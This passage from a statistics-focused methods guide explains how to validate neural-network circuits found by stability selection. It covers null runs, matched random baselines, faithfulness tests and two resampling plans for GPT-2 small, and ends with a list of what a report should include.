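Before seeing any results, the researcher should fix q, τ and the subsampling rule and set aside test prompts. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers commonly evaluate circuits on the data they used to find them, and their own study does the same. Comparing several settings requires a third set of prompts for choosing between them. Otherwise the test scores will favour the chosen setting, as they did when Anani and colleagues picked the best of nine combinations for GPT-2.

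### Null runs

A null run repeats the whole procedure on data from which the researcher has removed the signal, so every component it keeps is a false selection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

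Meinshausen and Bühlmann's analysis of a shuffled gene network is a good model for a null run. They used the same error limit as for the real data, and stability selection found almost no connections. In a regression, the researcher can shuffle the outcomes instead, which makes the test more realistic because it preserves the correlations between the predictors.

For image circuits, the researcher can draw 50 photographs at random from all categories and treat them as one category. Stability selection will still keep a neuron that responds to almost any photograph. It will also keep all 50 components from a selector that always returns the same 50.

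For language circuits, the obvious method of shuffling which corrupted prompt goes with which clean one may not remove the signal. If every clean prompt has a plural subject and every corrupted prompt a singular one, all the shuffled pairs still differ in number. If half the clean prompts are plural and half singular, about half the shuffled pairs still do. Shuffling also changes the EAP-IG scores, so the researcher has to run the model again.

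Swapping the answers is cleaner. In IOI, the usual measure of performance is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Swapping the names reverses the sign of this difference, and so of every edge's EAP-IG score on that prompt. The researcher can therefore create null data from the stored table of scores without running the model:

1. Subtract each edge's average score from all its scores. Without this step, edges with large, consistent effects would still have unusually large scores after the signs change, and some would pass by luck.
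2. For each prompt, toss a coin and reverse the signs of all its scores if it lands heads. Using the same sign for every edge preserves the correlations between edges.
3. Run the full procedure on the new table with the original q and τ, and count the edges it keeps.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses.

The signs must stay fixed throughout each null run so that a coincidence can recur across the overlapping halves, as it would in real data.

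Twenty null runs are enough for a basic test. If k of them keep at least as many edges as the real run, the p-value is (k + 1)/21, which is 0.048 for k = 0. This test shows only whether the real run keeps more edges than chance would produce, not whether any particular edge is relevant.

The number of edges kept also shows whether the bound on false selections is believable. Suppose 161 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have scores that vary ten times as much as the others', and no edge has a real effect. With q = 161 and τ = 0.9, the 2010 formula allows at most about one expected false selection. But the formula assumes exchangeability, which fails here because the noisy edges get extreme averages far more often than the rest. If the averages are normally distributed and independent, the run keeps about 16 edges, all of them false selections.

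A null run, in which the researcher shuffles the outcomes, can't detect false components that depend on real effects. For example, the Lasso selects X₃ because that variable tracks two real causes, and shuffling the outcomes removes this advantage.

Different nulls also test different claims. Replacing the model's weights with random ones shows whether the result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with those in a randomised network. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null one of the most consequential decisions in the study. Its simplest label test shuffles the labels marking which gene pairs regulate each other. A stricter version shuffles them only among pairs with similar coexpression and similar numbers of connections,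 so that neither property can explain the result.

### Matched comparisons

Smaller circuits can differ from larger ones for reasons that have nothing to do with voting, so the researcher should compare circuits of equal size. If stability selection keeps 120 edges, three comparisons are useful:

- the 120 highest-scoring edges from a single run on the full dataset
- a majority vote over the same subsamples, with q adjusted so that about 120 edges win
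- many random sets of 120 edges

The single run is the most important comparison because it is the alternative that needs the least computation. In their simulations, Meinshausen and Bühlmann counted a single run of the Lasso as successful if any penalty recovered a given share of the relevant variables without a false one. This gave the Lasso a generous advantage, because a researcher with real data would not know which penalty that was, and stability selection had to use a range of penalties fixed in advance.

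If the selector averages scores over many prompts, the single run on all the prompts may return almost the same edges as stability selection. Suppose the selector uses a fixed cutoff c, and an edge's scores on 1,000 prompts have mean m and standard deviation s. The edge's average score on a random half of the prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.032s, so the edge reaches a selection frequency of 0.9 when m is above about c + 0.04s, which is close to selecting edges by m alone. Stability selection then mainly provides selection frequencies and a bound on false selections, rather than a better circuit.

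Random sets of components are the easiest to beat. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that fewer than, say, 90% of random circuits are less faithful than the circuit being tested. If the circuit is more faithful than all 29 random circuits in a sample, the p-value is at most 0.9²⁹ = 0.047.

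The random circuits should contain a complete path from input to output. A harder comparison draws the random edges from those the selector returned on some subsamples, but on too few to meet the threshold. If these edges work as well as the kept ones, the vote has not separated useful edges from useless ones.

### Testing whether the model uses the components

The next check is to run the kept set on the test prompts with every other edge ablated. Méloux and colleagues measure circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different predictions. Unlike accuracy, circuit error gets worse when the circuit answers correctly where the full model is wrong. With 200 test prompts and an error of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points. Comparing the full output probabilities as well can reveal differences that don't change the top prediction.

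Shi and colleagues propose three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt.
- **Independence:** after the researcher ablates the circuit, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researcher added at random. With 120 edges and a significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0004 for each edge.

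The equivalence test passes a circuit that does much better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the other half, so the researcher still needs to measure agreement prompt by prompt. The minimality test can flag an edge as unnecessary because another part of the circuit does the same job.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. The four discovered in trained models all failed the equivalence test. One of these, which continues repeated sequences, passed the other two tests, and another, which completes documentation for computer code, passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues still found the discovered circuits to be far from random, so beating random circuits is only a minimum requirement.

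The last check uses examples where the behaviour should be absent. For an agreement circuit, the researcher can ablate the kept edges on prompts about years or names. If performance falls as much there as on agreement prompts, the edges are not specific to agreement. For an image circuit, the researcher can count how often the goldfish circuit outputs "goldfish" on photographs without goldfish.

### Two plans for 1,000 prompts

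Suppose a researcher has 1,000 independent prompts for finding a circuit in GPT-2 small, plus separate test prompts. Plan A limits how many edges are selected by chance. Plan B identifies edges whose majority vote does not depend on a few prompts. Both plans can use the same stored scores.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Subsamples | 50 complementary pairs | Delete each prompt with probability d = 0.9 |
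| Prompts per run | 500 | About 100, usually 81 to 119 |
| Runs | 100 | 100 to guess each decision, then 1,000 to test it |
| Selection size q | 161 | 161, but the radius is the same for any q |
| Threshold τ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Votes needed | 90 of 100 | 984 of 1,000 |
| Guarantee | At most one expected false edge, under the 2010 assumptions | No change to up to five prompts can reverse the majority vote |

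In Plan A, the expected number of false edges is at most 161²/(0.8 × 32,491) = 0.997. By Markov's inequality, the chance of five or more is at most 20%. If exchangeability is doubtful, the researcher can use Shah and Samworth's bound on unlikely edges instead.

An edge with 88 votes misses the threshold by less than one standard error. If the scores are stored, the researcher can easily increase the number of pairs to 500, and the bound that makes no shape assumption still holds. The researcher should decide on the larger number before seeing which edges are borderline.

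In Plan B, replacing five prompts can lower an edge's inclusion probability by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, so an edge above 0.95 stays above 0.54 and keeps its majority. With six replacements, its probability could fall below one half. The chance of deleting all 1,000 prompts and leaving an empty subsample is negligible.

To certify all the edges together at α = 0.001, each p-value must be at most 0.001/32,491, or about 0.00000003. Even if every run selects the edge, this takes at least 338 runs, because 0.95³³⁸ is the first power of 0.95 below that limit. With 1,000 runs, an edge can go unselected in up to 16 and still be certified.

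Plan B is much stricter about edges near the cutoff. In the simplified calculation above, an edge needs a mean score of about c + 0.20s to be certified in Plan B, compared with c + 0.04s to be kept in Plan A. If Plan A keeps an edge and Plan B abstains on it, the edge's score may be too close to the cutoff to certify with runs on 100 prompts. The abstention doesn't necessarily mean that the edge is false or depends on one strange prompt.

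The certificate applies only to the majority vote. With these settings, a single replacement can lower an edge's inclusion probability from 1.0 to 0.9, which changes its label from "in" to "abstain".

Both plans assume 1,000 independent prompts. If the prompts come from 20 templates, the researcher should draw whole templates. Plan A would use ten templates per half. Plan B would keep only two on average, and 12% of its subsamples would be empty, which is too many for a threshold of 0.95. The researcher would need more templates or a lower deletion probability, which would reduce the radius.

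### What to report

Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index between circuits from bootstrap samples, along with how much the circuit error varies. They also want researchers to justify their settings. For stability selection, readers need the following information:

- **Resampling unit:** whether the researcher drew single prompts, clean–corrupted pairs or whole templates, and how many there were.
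- **Subsample rule:** complementary pairs, or independent deletion with its probability d. With deletion, the report should explain what happened to empty subsamples.
- **Selector and selection size:** the scoring method, the type of ablation, q and the total number of components p. If q varied between runs, the report should give its average and range.
- **Threshold:** τ, when the researcher chose it, and which bound or certificate it belongs to. A bound needs its assumptions stated, and a certificate needs its radius and confidence level.
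- **Number of runs:** the total, not just the number of pairs.
- **Histogram of selection frequencies:** the whole distribution, including components that failed. If nearly all the frequencies are close to 0 or 1, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If many are between 0.8 and 0.95, moving τ slightly would change the circuit. With thousands of components at zero, a logarithmic scale makes the rest visible.
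- **Share abstained:** for a certificate, the percentage of components labelled "abstain", both among all components and among those in the ordinary circuit. The first figure can look reassuringly small because most edges in a large network are easy to exclude.
- **Results of the checks:** the number of components kept in each null run, the scores of the matched circuits, and the circuit error on test prompts, as well as the effects of ablation where the behaviour is present and where it is absent. Failed checks belong in the report too, as do any settings that the researcher tried and abandoned.
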